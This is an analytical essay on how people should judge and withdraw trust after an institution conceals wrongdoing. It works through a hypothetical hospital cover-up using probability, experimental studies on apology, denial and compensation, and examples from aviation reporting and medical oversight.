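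That changes if careless hospitals are better at keeping secrets. Suppose half of the concealments at careful hospitals come out, because nurses there speak up, but only one in twenty at careless hospitals, where nurses are afraid to. Each kind of hospital then has a concealment exposed in 0.5 per cent of years, so the exposure is no evidence of which kind this one is. The man should ask how the story came out. The nurse wrote to the regulator because her managers were hiding the truth, which is different evidence from a hospital's own auditors finding a false record and publishing it.

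### What a clean record can rule out

Statisticians use the rule of three to judge a record with no failures. If something has not failed in *n* independent trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the 95 per cent confidence level. This is because the chance of no failures, with a failure rate of *p*, is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls to 5 per cent when *pn* is about 3. A surgeon who has done 300 operations without a fatal error may therefore still have a fatal error rate of one in a hundred. About one in twenty surgeons with that rate would complete 300 operations without a fatal error.

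The rule of three is only rough for a record as short as ten years. The exact upper limit is 26 per cent a year, so ten clean years do not by themselves rule out a hospital that does something seriously wrong every four years. The man's chance was only 4 per cent because he started by assuming that most hospitals are careful and that even careless ones conceal wrongs only one year in ten. It would take about 300 clean years to show from a hospital's record alone that its rate is below 1 per cent a year. An inspector could instead look at 300 hospitals for one year each, but she would learn only the average rate across those hospitals.

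When there are many trials, a first failure raises the plausible failure rate less than people might expect. If the surgeon has one fatal error in his 300 operations rather than none, the highest fatal error rate consistent with his record rises from 1 to 1.6 per cent.

All this assumes someone has counted the failures honestly, and institutions often do the counting themselves. If one firm has 20 safety incidents in a year and publishes 95 per cent of them, its list has 19 entries. If another has 60 and publishes 5 per cent, its list has 3. Someone who compares the lists will think the first firm is about six times as dangerous as the second, although it had a third as many incidents. If people choose between firms this way, they reward the second for publishing so few of its incidents.

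Dividing each firm's total by the share of incidents it publishes would correct the error, but outsiders seldom know that share. They can sometimes estimate it from a source the firm does not control, such as court files or insurance claims. Suppose a journalist finds 20 incidents at the second firm in court files, and only one of them is on the firm's list. The firm seems to publish about one in twenty, so its 3 entries suggest about 60 incidents. The estimate will tend to be too low if incidents that reach court are also harder for the firm to leave out.

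People seem to discount a record that cannot include bad news. *The Value of Bad Ratings* (Keser and Späth, 2020) reports a laboratory experiment in which participants decided whether to trust one another after seeing ratings from earlier rounds. They trusted each other significantly less when they could leave only a positive rating or none than when they could also leave a negative one.

### Failures of skill and failures of honesty

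The surgeon's first error was a *competence failure*, in which people try to keep a commitment but fall short because they lack the skill or make a slip. The managers' lie was an *integrity failure*, in which people knowingly break a commitment or deceive someone about it. A single failure of one kind can be much stronger evidence than a single failure of the other.

Suppose a good surgeon makes a fatal error once in 500 operations and a poor one once in 100. A patient is alarmed to learn that her surgeon has made one such error, then learns that he has done 500 operations. That record is about eleven times as probable for a good surgeon as for a poor one, so she should think better of him than before she asked. Nobody can make the same calculation for the medical director's honesty, because there is no record of the days when he could have lied safely but told the truth. Even a record of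 those days would prove little, because dishonest people also tell the truth when it suits them.

*You are fair, but I expect you to also behave unfairly* (Rusconi, Sacchi and colleagues, 2017) describes a theory that the psychologists Reeder and Brewer proposed in 1979. According to the theory, most people assume that some traits limit what a person can do and others don't. They assume that a very intelligent person can do something stupid but a very unintelligent one cannot do something brilliant, so they learn more about someone's intelligence from one brilliant act than from one stupid act. When judging morality, they assume that very dishonest people can behave honestly when it benefits them but very honest people will seldom do something very dishonest, so they learn more about someone's honesty from a single grave lie than from a single truthful statement.

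Reeder tested these assumptions with other colleagues. They asked participants how likely people with various traits were to act against those traits if rewarded for it. Participants thought a very dishonest person was more likely to try to act very honestly than a very honest person was to try to act very dishonestly. The pattern reversed for intelligence, where participants thought a very intelligent person could more easily pass for a very unintelligent one than the other way around. In 1987 Skowronski and Carlston asked how likely people described simply as honest, dishonest, intelligent or stupid were to act out of character, and again found opposite patterns for morality and ability. They argued that people weigh an act by how well it separates one kind of person from another, which is close to weighing it by its likelihood ratio.

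A simpler rule may explain both patterns. *Diagnostic value underlies asymmetric updating of impressions* (Mende-Siedlecki, Baron and Todorov) found that people give more weight to behaviour they think is rare, and that they think great ability and serious immorality are both rare. Rarity is a useful shortcut, but it can mislead. Because murders by hospital porters are very rare, people may judge a whole hospital by one, even though such murders are nearly as rare at bad hospitals as at good ones.

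One telling fact can outweigh a good deal of earlier information. In six experiments, Cone and Ferguson studied implicit evaluations, the quick likes and dislikes that psychologists infer from people's reactions in speeded tests. They found that one new fact could completely reverse an impression formed minutes before, if people thought it revealed what the person they were judging was really like. Earlier research had suggested that a single new fact hardly changes implicit evaluations.

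Doubts about honesty can also affect how people view skill. *When does competence matter* (Zheng, 2023) found, in four experiments with a game in which players entrust money to a partner, that the effect of the partner's competence on trust depended on the partner's character. This is sensible, because skill makes an honest accountant more useful but makes a thieving one harder to catch.

These experiments were about individuals, and the contrast is less sharp for a hospital. A lie by one of its 4,000 employees is weak evidence about the others, unless the liar, like the two managers, controls the hospital's records. Competence failures can also turn into integrity failures. Somebody probably made a mistake if a ward gives the wrong dose once, but if it happens every month for a year and the managers know, they have stopped trying to do what they committed to do. Managers have an obvious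 motive to describe an integrity failure as a competence failure or, as in this case, as a complication for which nobody was to blame.

### Everyday lapses

Baumeister, Bratslavsky and colleagues (2001) suggested that bad things may outweigh equally good ones as a general law of psychology. Research on ability is an exception, and later studies found that the pattern for morality can also disappear or reverse when the behaviour is ordinary.

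Wojciszke and colleagues (reviewed by Rusconi and colleagues) told participants about two good and two bad acts by the same person. Participants gave the bad acts more weight when the acts were extreme, such as returning extra change to a shop (good) or driving away after causing an accident (bad). The difference disappeared when the acts were moderate, such as admitting to an examiner that one doesn't know the answer (good) or pushing into a queue (bad).

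Rusconi and colleagues then looked at expectations about ordinary people. They asked 48 Italian students how likely an honest person was to behave dishonestly, how likely a dishonest person was to behave honestly, and so on through 15 moral traits. On average the students put the chance of a good person behaving badly 5.6 percentage points higher than the chance of a bad person behaving well. Two more studies gave the same result. One asked 52 students how many times out of ten each person would act out of character, and the other asked about specific acts, such as leaving out some information. If people believe this, they should learn slightly less from a small unfair act than from a small fair one, which is the reverse of what Reeder and Brewer proposed for serious acts.

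*Judgments of warmth and competence in a computerized paradigm* (Jørgensen, Bäckström and Björklund, 2017) describes an experiment in which participants got to know several people at once, as they might at a party. The researchers told 72 Swedish students about ten things that each of eight imaginary neighbours had done, one at a time, and the students adjusted a rating of each neighbour's warmth from 0 to 100. Warmth in this research includes honesty as well as friendliness, and one of the colder acts was arriving late for an important meeting and falsely blaming the bus. Ratings of the mostly warm neighbours rose by 19 points and ratings of the mostly cold ones fell by 22, a difference small enough to be chance. When the students predicted what the neighbours would do next, warm behaviour influenced them more than cold behaviour did. A similar experiment on competence with 96 students found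 no clear difference between the effects of success and failure either.

These results are consistent with the earlier ones if people consider how well an act distinguishes good people from bad. Many honest people have falsely blamed a bus for being late, so that excuse is only weak evidence of dishonesty, with a likelihood ratio not far above 1. Falsifying a cause of death is much stronger evidence because few honest people have done it. The experiments on everyday behaviour therefore give little support to the lawyer's case on the concealment. They would support him if a patient had lost faith in the hospital because a receptionist invented an excuse for a late appointment.

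### Is trust too easy to lose?

Studies of trust in institutions mostly find that bad news changes people's trust more than good news does. Slovic (1993), in *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, asked 103 students how 45 imaginary news items would change their trust in the managers of a nearby nuclear power plant. Reports of a cover-up reduced trust a great deal, while a year without safety problems did little to increase it. *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs* (Poortinga and Pidgeon, 2004) found a similar difference in a survey of 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food. Two surveys about nuclear power and the food supply, reported in *New Information and Social Trust* (2002), found that reactions to news depended both on whether it was good or bad and on how much people already trusted the industry.

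Bad behavior can also affect people's trust in strangers more than good behavior does. *Is Bad Always Stronger Than Good?* (Liang, 2026) describes an experiment with 1,973 people in China. Some read a news story about a street seller who changed his frying oil every day, some read about a restaurant manager who kept using old oil, and some read neither. They all then said how far most people can be trusted. The bad story lowered trust by 0.43 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the answers varied), and the good story raised it by 0.23.

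Experience has a similar effect to news. *For Consumers, Distrust Outweighs Trust*, from the McCombs School of Business, describes 21 studies by Annabelle Roberts, Emma Levine and Jane Risen, in which nearly 12,000 people either played games for money or imagined situations such as telling a colleague a secret. When someone betrayed their trust, participants became less willing to trust a different person, and this drop was about twice as large as the rise after someone honored their trust. Losing all their money to an algorithm did not make them trust other algorithms less. Roberts suggests that people do not lump algorithms together as they do human strangers.

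Much of this asymmetry is reasonable. In the hospital example, one concealment has as much weight as 24 clean years, so giving a cover-up and a quiet year equal weight would be a serious mistake. Slovic's students reacted strongly to cover-ups and barely to quiet years, which is roughly right by this calculation.

Bad news also affects reasonable people's trust more than good news does without making them more suspicious on average. After ten clean years, the man thinks there is a 4.1 per cent chance that the hospital is careless. In the eleventh year there is a 1.4 per cent chance of a concealment, which would raise that figure by 26 percentage points, and a 98.6 per cent chance of a clean year, which would lower it by less than half a point. Weighted by their probabilities, the two changes cancel out. They must, because if he could expect to be more suspicious next year, he should be more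 suspicious already. His trust should therefore grow slowly in most years and fall sharply in a few. An experiment that presents one good story and one bad one cannot show whether people get this balance right, because it leaves out how often each kind of event happens.

Some of the asymmetry is harder to defend. One restaurant manager's old oil is almost no evidence about whether most people in China can be trusted, because a reporter could find such a manager whether or not most people were honest. Liang's participants had reason to be wary of that restaurant, and perhaps of restaurants with lax inspections. Someone who reads about the hospital would make the same mistake by losing faith in every hospital in the country. With a thousand hospitals, there would be a scandal somewhere in most years even if nearly all of them were careful.

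People may also confuse what is likely with what is safe to assume. Rusconi and colleagues think their participants expected good people to misbehave partly as a way of protecting themselves, since being let down by someone they trusted would hurt them more than being pleasantly surprised by someone they didn't. That can be a good reason for the man to take precautions, but not to believe that the hospital is careless. If he treats it as a reason for both, he will count the same danger twice, once when he estimates the risk and again when he decides what to do about it.

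Distrust also removes the chance to discover that it is mistaken. Denrell (2005), in *Why Most People Disapprove of Me*, points out that people who form a bad impression of someone tend to avoid that person and so learn nothing more, whereas people with a wrongly good impression keep meeting the person and discover their mistake. Bad impressions can therefore outlast good ones even if people weigh everything they see correctly. *Why So Cynical?* tested a similar idea with short videos of strangers. Participants decided whether to trust each stranger with money, and they greatly underestimated how many would have honoured that trust. People normally find out only about those they trust, but participants who found out about every stranger became less cynical.

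If the man has his hip replaced in the next town, he will never see how his own hospital would have treated him. His opinion of it could stay as it was when he read the nurse's letter, even if the hospital is honest for the next twenty years. To avoid that, he needs information he can get without being a patient there, such as inspectors' reports or the experience of neighbours who kept their appointments.

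## Whether good conduct before or after a wrong makes up for it

The chair of the hospital's charity still thinks ten good years should count for something against a lie and three deaths, and the new board hopes its future conduct will count too. Whether they are right depends on how people should combine good conduct with bad. People could keep a *running balance*, adding good deeds to a total and subtracting bad ones. They could set a *threshold*, a degree of wrong that no benefit can outweigh. Or they could keep *separate ledgers*, deciding for each question which good and bad conduct is relevant to it.

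### The running balance

The chair keeps a running balance of good and bad conduct, which would explain why most patients forgive a good hospital for a rude receptionist. But suppose the stroke unit saves 50 lives a year. If the balance counts lives, the managers could hide 49 deaths a year and the balance would still be positive. Making each hidden death cancel a thousand saved lives would not solve the problem, because a hospital that saved more than a thousand could hide a death and still have a positive balance.

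The balance also gives the hospital credit for doing what it already had to do. A borrower who has repaid nine loans on time must still repay the tenth. Sentencing guidelines in England and Wales do let judges reduce a sentence for good character, but judges should normally give it less weight the more serious the offence. If the offender used his good name to commit the offence, it may even count against him. The hospital's managers did something similar, since the hospital's good record was part of the reason the families accepted the phrase "known complication".

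Another objection is that the people who benefited were not the person who was harmed. Rawls complained that utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's gains and losses, ignores the distinction between persons. Robert Nozick made a similar point in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). A man who goes to the dentist accepts pain now to spare himself worse pain later. But the lie harmed the second patient's widow, while the stroke unit treated strangers. Telling her about the unit doesn't answer her complaint, because the hospital owed her the truth about her husband whatever it did for anyone else. Even if the unit had once saved her own life, she never agreed to accept a lie in return.

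This objection matters much less for prediction. The man with the bad hip wants to know how the hospital will treat him, and its treatment of strangers is evidence of that. In the earlier calculation, the ten clean years made carelessness less likely even after the concealment. So the chair is right that the record should affect what the man expects, but wrong to think it reduces what the managers are to blame for. Who benefited still matters for prediction, though. If the hospital treats its private patients well and hides its errors from poor families, the private patients' experience is very weak evidence of how it will treat a poor family.

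### A threshold

Buchanan and Keohane use a threshold when they say that an institution's success at liberalising trade does not excuse human rights abuses. Under a threshold, a hospital cannot earn permission to hide deaths by doing good work elsewhere, and its managers know in advance that a good stroke unit will not excuse them.

The threshold works badly as a rule for closing hospitals. If falsifying a cause of death crosses it, the regulator must close the only emergency department within an hour's drive, and some people who had nothing to do with the lie will die in ambulances. If falsification falls short of the threshold, the rule doesn't help her decide what else to do. The threshold works better as a rule about who may hold an office. The regulator could bar anyone who has falsified a cause of death from ever controlling a hospital's records again, however many lives that person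 has saved. The town would lose two managers but keep its hospital.

### Separate ledgers

With separate ledgers, the stroke unit's ten years of good work count differently for different people. They don't reduce what the hospital owes the widow. They matter to the man with the bad hip only to the extent that they are evidence about orthopaedics. The regulator should consider the stroke unit because its future patients have claims of their own. If the unit had moved to another hospital last month, its record would give the regulator almost no reason to keep this one open.

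The hospital's lawyer could abuse this method by entering the lie under "communications", where it would affect nothing else. But the lie belongs in every ledger that depends on the managers' honesty, including the one for surgical figures.

Even with separate ledgers, the regulator has to compare the patients she would protect by closing the hospital with those she would endanger, and she may still refuse to leave certain people in charge whatever the result. But she should first decide whether she is trying to protect future patients or answer the widow, because this kind of weighing makes sense only for the first.

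### When is a wrong a one-off?

The lawyer may prefer to treat the concealment as a one-off and not count it at all. Suchman (1995), in *Managing Legitimacy*, argued that an organisation can occasionally depart from society's norms and stay legitimate because people dismiss the departures as unique. By legitimacy he meant a general perception that an organisation's actions are proper, so his claim is about public belief, not moral standing. He called legitimacy pragmatic when it depends on people's self-interest, moral when it depends on their approval, and cognitive when they take the organisation for granted. A town with one hospital may go on supporting it out of need and habit long after people have stopped approving of it.

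Whether people are right to dismiss a wrong as a one-off depends on what caused it and whether the cause is still there. Uniqueness is a poor test, because any wrong is unique if someone describes it in enough detail. The majority in *Connick* relied on such a detail when they set aside four earlier convictions because none involved scientific evidence. If a porter with no history of violence murders a patient, and the police re-examine other deaths on his shifts and find nothing suspicious, people may reasonably treat the murder as a one-off. In the case of the hidden deaths, the managers responsible have gone, but their successors will be just as afraid of a scandal. Until someone from outside rereads the files, nobody can know that these were the only deaths the hospital hid.

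People should also keep count of the wrongs they have dismissed. Someone who dismissed both concealments in the earlier calculation as unique would still put the chance of carelessness at 4 per cent, when it should be 81 per cent.

### Does a good reputation protect an institution?

Some business researchers treat a good name as a kind of insurance. Godfrey (2005), in *The Relationship Between Corporate Philanthropy and Shareholder Wealth*, summed up the idea as "good deeds earn chits". A firm that gives to good causes builds up what he calls moral capital, and when something goes wrong, people are more willing to believe it meant no harm.

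Godfrey, Merrill and Hansen (2009), in *The Relationship Between Corporate Social Responsibility and Shareholder Value*, tested whether socially responsible activities protect a firm's share price when it faces legal or regulatory action. They studied 178 such actions between 1993 and 2003, comparing each firm's share price around the time of the bad news with the price predicted from the wider market. Firms got some protection from activities aimed at society at large, but none from activities aimed at their trading partners. One explanation is that treating customers well is good for business anyway, so it is weaker evidence of good motives.

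This is evidence about investors, who may only be guessing how lenient regulators and juries will be. It doesn't show that generous firms deserve the benefit of the doubt. For a patient, almost the opposite is true. He would learn less about how a hospital will treat him from its paying for the town's fireworks than from how it has treated other patients.

A good reputation can also increase the damage from a wrong. Rhee and Haunschild's *The liability of good reputation* (2006) studied American car recalls from 1975 to 1999 and found that respected makers suffered a larger market penalty. The paper tested whether a defect would hurt a respected maker more because buyers expected better, or less because reputations change slowly.

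The two results are compatible because a reputation for generosity differs from a reputation for quality. A lawsuit doesn't show that a firm's gifts to charity were worthless, but a recall contradicts its claim to build reliable cars. Firms with bad names also have less trust to lose, so a respected hospital can lose more trust than a distrusted one and still be trusted far more afterwards. With the likelihood ratio of 10 used earlier, a concealment raises the chance of carelessness from 4 to 30 per cent for a hospital with ten clean years, an increase of 26 percentage points. If people already put that chance at 80 per cent, it rises by only 18 points, to 98.

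Buyers should be careful about punishing car makers for recalls at all. *Attribute-based product reputation as a market signal* (Cavazos, Rutherford and Shahzad, 2023) covers 17,879 recalls by 15 car makers between 1967 and 2016, roughly two dozen a year for each maker. Recalls this common are weak evidence against any one maker, and a maker that expects a heavy penalty has a reason to delay its next recall.

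An institution that has lost its good name may be slow to recover it. Chicago Booth's *The moral tipping point* describes research by Nadav Klein and Ed O'Brien, who found that people needed more evidence to decide that someone's character had improved than to decide that it had declined. The Swedish experiment, in which kind and unkind acts by imaginary neighbours moved ratings about equally, measured something different. Its students adjusted a score, whereas Klein and O'Brien's participants had to decide when someone had really changed, and people can raise their opinion of someone steadily without being ready to say that. The new board should expect the town to be slow to decide that the hospital has improved. That caution would be reasonable, since good conduct while inspectors are watching is weak evidence of how the hospital will behave when they leave.

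### Apology and denial

The hospital's new board has to say something about the concealment. Kim, Ferrin and colleagues tested whether an apology or a denial does more to restore trust in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (2004). They asked 200 students to play a manager hiring a tax accountant and showed them a video of an applicant's interview, in which the recruiter said she had heard that the applicant once filed a tax return that understated a client's income. Some participants heard that the applicant hadn't known the tax rules, and others that she had understated the income on purpose. The applicant then either apologised and promised it wouldn't happen again, or denied the accusation and blamed office politics.

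In a second experiment, 444 students also read a ruling by an accountancy board that found her guilty or cleared her. The table gives their average ratings of her integrity, out of 7.

| Accusation | What participants learned afterwards | She apologised | She denied it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incompetence | Nothing | 5.32 | 4.27 |
| Dishonesty | Nothing | 2.73 | 4.39 |
| Incompetence | She was guilty | 4.60 | 2.62 |
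| Dishonesty | She was guilty | 2.63 | 2.72 |
| Incompetence | She was innocent | 5.34 | 5.07 |
| Dishonesty | She was innocent | 3.39 | 5.30 |

Apologising worked better than denial for incompetence, but not for dishonesty, where denial worked better. Kim and colleagues explain this by the asymmetry that Reeder and Brewer proposed, in which people give weight to a promise to improve after a mistake but take an apology for fraud as confirmation of dishonesty.

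The fourth row is the most worrying. When the applicant was guilty of dishonesty, participants thought no worse of her integrity if she had also lied about it. They were less willing to hire her, with an average score of 2.82 out of 7 against 4.07 if she had apologised, but Kim and colleagues warn that this penalty may be too small to stop guilty people from lying.

Later experiments mostly agree that apologising for incompetence leads to more trust than denying it. *Of first impressions, shattered trust, and apology* (Maliqi, Lalot and Quiamzade, 2025) reports the same result from a similar interview used with 204 employees in Switzerland. Good news about the applicant then raised trust further, but applicants who had apologised were still trusted more than those who had denied the accusation.

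The evidence about dishonesty is more mixed. In *Denial outperforms apology in repairing organizational trust despite strong evidence of guilt*, Fuoli, van de Weijer and Paradis (2017) gave 282 students in Sweden news stories about a fictional energy company accused of bribing foreign officials. When the evidence was weak, students rated the company's integrity at 3.59 out of 7 if it denied the bribes and 2.44 if it apologised. When there was hidden-camera footage of an official taking the money, they still rated it higher after a denial (3.16) than after an apology (2.43), though denial no longer made them more willing to rely on the company. The students didn't find the footage conclusive, and they answered straight after reading, so the experiment can't show what happens when a company's denial is later disproved.

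*Communication after an integrity-based trust violation* describes an experiment in which 368 people found an organisation's apology more credible than an excuse or a refusal to apologise, but the apology also made the organisation seem more responsible for the violation. Ferrin, Kim and colleagues (2007), in *Silence Speaks Volumes*, found that refusing to comment does not dispel suspicion of dishonesty and, after a failure of competence, offers no promise to improve.

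These experiments measure which responses help the accused, and those responses may be bad for everyone else. A denial should reassure the man with the bad hip only if guilty hospitals are less likely than innocent ones to issue one. If nearly all hospitals deny everything, guilty or not, the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and he should ignore the denial. An admission is better evidence of honesty when the institution could have kept the wrong secret. The board's apology for the three deaths is weak evidence because the nurse had already exposed them. If the board searched the old files, found a fourth death that nobody outside the hospital knew about, and told the family, the man would have a much better reason to think the hospital had changed.

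People may doubt an apology even when it is a good one. Szanton and colleagues (2025) cite a study of public apologies for sexual misconduct during the #MeToo movement, in which even the best apologies got slightly negative ratings. They add that people may suspect anyone who apologises in public of trying to protect their reputation.

### Compensation and changes that outsiders can check

The board could also pay the families. In *Is Trust for Sale?*, Haesevoets, Reinders Folmer and Van Hiel (2015) asked 141 Americans to imagine that one person had cost another $100, through either a lack of skill or dishonesty, and had then paid back nothing, $100 or $150. In a second study, 137 Belgian students watched someone they believed was another student solve puzzles for money. In one version, the player did badly throughout. In the other, he solved every puzzle when playing for himself but only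 a few when playing for a partner, then blamed a lack of skill. The partner lost €3, and the player then paid the partner nothing, €3 or €9. The students then chose whether to work with the player or the partner on another task.

In both studies, repayment restored trust after a failure of competence but not after dishonesty, and paying more than the loss never helped. This makes sense because a cheat can afford to pay back what he took. The hospital should still compensate the families, since it owes them the money whether or not paying increases trust. But paying them on condition that they keep quiet would add to the concealment.

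Voluntary apologies, compensation and structural changes seem to restore trust by making people think the wrong is less likely to happen again. *A cognitive process model of trust repair* (2020) proposes this explanation and tests it in two experiments. Using 38 real apologies by organisations and ratings from 298 Americans, Rhodes, Yamaguchi and Clarke (2025) similarly found that apologies that also spoke of achieving something better or preventing harm restored more trust than bare statements of regret. Gao and Yan's *Verbal or Written?* (2022) found in three experiments that written apologies worked better than spoken ones after dishonesty, perhaps because people can later hold the writer to them.

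Promises to prevent further harm can be as empty as expressions of regret, so the man should look for changes that would work even if the new managers were dishonest. England and Wales made one in 2024, when independent medical examiners began to review the cause of every death that a coroner doesn't investigate. The idea gained support after an inquiry into Harold Shipman, a family doctor who murdered his patients and certified many of their deaths himself. Such an examiner might have questioned the phrase "known complication" before the third patient had surgery.

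In *How Can It Be Made Right Again?*, Sharma, Schoorman and Ballinger (2022) call repair complete when trust returns to its level before the wrong. This hospital's patients shouldn't be expected to return to that level, because their earlier trust rested partly on false records. The man may now have good reason to rely on the hospital's death certificates, because someone else checks them, but still have little reason to trust the people who run it.

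### Institutional betrayal

An institution's response to a wrong can also add to the harm. The psychologist Jennifer Freyd uses the term *institutional betrayal* for wrongs that an institution does to people who depend on it. In *Institutional Betrayal and Institutional Courage*, she counts failing to prevent wrongdoing by individuals within the institution, or to support the victims afterwards, as examples.

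In *Dangerous Safe Havens*, Smith and Freyd (2013) surveyed 345 women at an American university, 233 of whom reported at least one unwanted sexual experience. Of those 233, 46 per cent said that an institution, most often the university, had contributed in at least one of seven ways. Fifty women said it had created an environment in which such experiences seemed like no big deal, 21 said it had made the experiences hard to report, 20 said it had covered them up, and five said it had punished the women themselves.

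Smith and Freyd report that sexual assault was linked to more severe symptoms in women who had also experienced institutional betrayal, for four of the six kinds of symptom they measured. But their table marks the effect as statistically significant for only two of the four, anxiety and a group of symptoms associated with sexual abuse. They also asked about everything in a single survey, so women with worse symptoms may have remembered the institution's behaviour as worse.

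These findings may not apply to hospitals, but the idea describes what the families went through. They lost someone, and then the people they turned to for an explanation deceived them. A board that later tells its lawyers to fight the families would betray them again, and nothing the hospital does for other patients would change that.

### How punishing disclosure teaches concealment

Suppose a manager discovers a fatal error and thinks only of himself. Admitting it will cost him *a*. Hiding it will cost him *c* if someone finds out, which has a probability of *q*. He does better by admitting it only if

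*a* < *qc*

If one in five concealed mistakes comes to light, someone who makes a mistake does better by admitting it only if the penalty for being caught is more than five times the penalty for confessing. If people punish both equally, he does better to hide the mistake whenever he has any chance of getting away with it. Kim's participants came close to punishing both equally when they gave a dishonest applicant the same low integrity rating whether or not she had confessed.

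Raising *c* works only up to a point, since a manager can lose his career only once. It also gives someone who has already hidden one death a stronger reason to hide the next. It is usually better to raise *q* by protecting nurses who speak up or sending in outside examiners. Lowering *a* works too, but *a* should not be zero for every wrong. A surgeon who operated drunk should not escape punishment by reporting himself the next morning, though he might reasonably get a lighter punishment than if he had hidden it. An honest slip reported at once usually needs no punishment.

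Patients also punish openness if they leave whichever hospital publishes the most errors. The daughter's rule, that one deliberate lie is enough to end trust, doesn't punish openness. She could have forgiven the surgeon's error if the hospital had told her family about it, so a manager who knew her views would have had a reason to tell the family. But her rule gives a manager who has already lied no reason to confess.

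### Confidential reporting in aviation

After a crash in December 1974, American aviation made it less risky to admit mistakes. TWA Flight 514 had hit a mountain on its way to Dulles Airport, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood their approach clearance and descended too early. About six weeks before, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mistake. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

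The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates American flying, set up a national reporting scheme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the body that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA began to collect the reports instead. NASA removes names and other identifying details before it shares what it has learned. The regulator will generally not fine a pilot or suspend his licence for a violation if he reports it within ten days, didn't commit it deliberately, and has had a clean enforcement record for the past five years. The scheme has received more than two million reports.

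The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents, so it would not have helped anyone at the hospital once a patient had died. It is meant for near misses, such as an operation in which the surgeon's hands shook but the patient recovered. Pilots also have a stronger motive than surgeons to report a danger, since they are on the plane.

Because reporting is voluntary, the number of reports doesn't show how often mistakes happen. Removing the names protects the people who report, but it also keeps passengers from using the reports to decide which airline to trust. An institution that published only anonymous reports like these would be asking people to trust it without showing its record.

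Confidential reporting also does little about people who benefit from staying silent. In a 2021 agreement with American prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the regulator about flight-control software on the 737 MAX. The software had contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. A theatre nurse could use a confidential scheme to report a surgeon's near misses before anyone died, but the medical director and chief executive would not have used it to report themselves.

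## How much trust to withdraw

The man with the bad hip has options besides keeping or cancelling his appointment. He could keep it and pay a surgeon from another hospital to look at his scans first. He could have the hip replaced in the next town and still use his own hospital for blood tests. People who say they have lost trust in the hospital may mean that they will do something as mild as this, or that they want the hospital shut, which requires much better grounds.

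### Degrees of withdrawal

| What a person does | Example | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Checks more | Has an outside surgeon read his scans | Doubt |
| Relies on the hospital for less | Uses the blood clinic but not the operating theatres | Doubt about the theatres |
| Keeps an alternative | Registers with the hospital in the next town as well | Doubt |
| Leaves | Moves all his care there | Doubt |
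| Demands outside oversight | Asks the regulator to reread old files | Doubt, and reason to think insiders could hide the truth |
| Supports closure | Asks the regulator to revoke the licence | Proof of a grave wrong by the hospital, or of grave danger |

The man doesn't have to justify himself to the hospital if he checks up on it, uses it less, keeps an alternative or leaves, because it has no right to his custom. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman called leaving an organisation *exit* and complaining to it *voice*. A rumour can be enough to justify exit, but not to justify repeating it in the local paper, because that could ruin an innocent surgeon.

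People who decide for others also need more than a vague doubt to justify withdrawing trust. A family doctor who sends all her patients to the next town makes each of them travel farther, so she should be able to say what she is protecting them from.

Outside oversight costs money and takes honest staff's time, so people should have some reason for demanding it. But they shouldn't have to prove wrongdoing first. While the managers were hiding the deaths, the families couldn't have proved it, because the managers held the files. It should be enough that a death was unexplained and the only people who could explain it had a motive to lie.

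If a regulator closes a hospital, nurses lose their jobs and the town loses an emergency department. Adams puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to use force, and suspicion does not meet it. If the roof is about to collapse, the regulator needs to prove the danger but not anyone's guilt.

### A rule for when to rely

The man is free to leave, but leaving may still be unwise. Suppose that relying on an institution gains someone *b* if all goes well and loses them *L* if it does not, compared with not relying on it. If the chance of its going badly is *p*, relying is worth (1 − *p*)*b* − *pL* on average. This is more than zero only if

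*p* < *b*/(*b* + *L*)

To use the earlier forecasts in this rule, we need someone who would lose from any concealed wrong at the hospital in the coming year, whoever it harmed. A health insurer deciding whether to send its customers there for another year is roughly in that position, because another scandal would damage its reputation. The table applies the rule to such an insurer, with each forecast risk in brackets.

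| | Highest acceptable risk | Ten clean years (1.4%) | One wrong (3.7%) | Two wrongs (8.3%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *L* is 50 times *b* | 2.0% | Rely | Leave | Leave |
| *L* is 10 times *b* | 9.1% | Rely | Rely | Rely |

Two insurers can agree on every fact about the hospital and still make different decisions if one has more to lose. An insurer with a lot to lose should leave after one act of wrongdoing, as the daughter would, while one with less to lose can stay even after two and would find the lawyer's plea for patience quite reasonable.

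The man's own risk is far below 3.7 per cent, because a concealed wrong would probably harm only a few patients. If it harmed one in a thousand, his risk would be 0.0037 per cent. But he could lose his life, and all he gains by staying is a shorter drive. If he thinks the loss would be 50,000 times as great as the gain, the highest risk he should accept is 0.002 per cent, so one concealment is enough reason for him to leave.

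Checking an institution can make it unnecessary to leave it. Suppose the cautious insurer could pay an outside doctor to review the hospital's deaths every month, which would cut the risk from 3.7 to 1 per cent. Relying on the hospital would then be worth *b* − 0.01 × 51*b*, or 0.49*b*, before paying the doctor. If the reviews cost less than that, the insurer should stay and pay for them.

### What the rule leaves out

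The rule values the alternative at zero, which is rarely right. If the alternative is worth *a* on average, the limit becomes (*b* − *a*)/(*b* + *L*). For a stroke patient, the alternative to this hospital may be no treatment in time. If that is as bad as the worst the hospital could do to her, *a* is −*L* and the limit is 100 per cent, so she should go there however little she trusts its managers.

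The hospital in the next town has risks too. Suppose that it has also had ten clean years, so its risk is 1.4 per cent, and that *L* is 30 times *b*. The simple rule gives a limit of 3.2 per cent, so the insurer should leave after one wrong. Counting the other hospital's risk raises the limit to 4.6 per cent, so the insurer should stay.

The rule also counts only what happens to the person deciding. If most patients who can afford the journey go elsewhere, the hospital may have to close wards that poorer patients need. But patients who stay may help keep bad managers in their jobs.

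Finally, the rule treats a lie only as a hazard with a probability and a severity. The daughter might refuse to return even if she had proof that the risk was tiny, because she does not want to deal with people who lied about her parent's death. She is entitled to refuse, but she shouldn't tell her neighbours that the hospital is therefore dangerous.

### Tuskegee

From 1932 to 1972, the United States Public Health Service watched syphilis run its course in hundreds of Black men around Tuskegee, Alabama. Its doctors withheld treatment even after penicillin had become the standard cure. Newspapers exposed the study in 1972.

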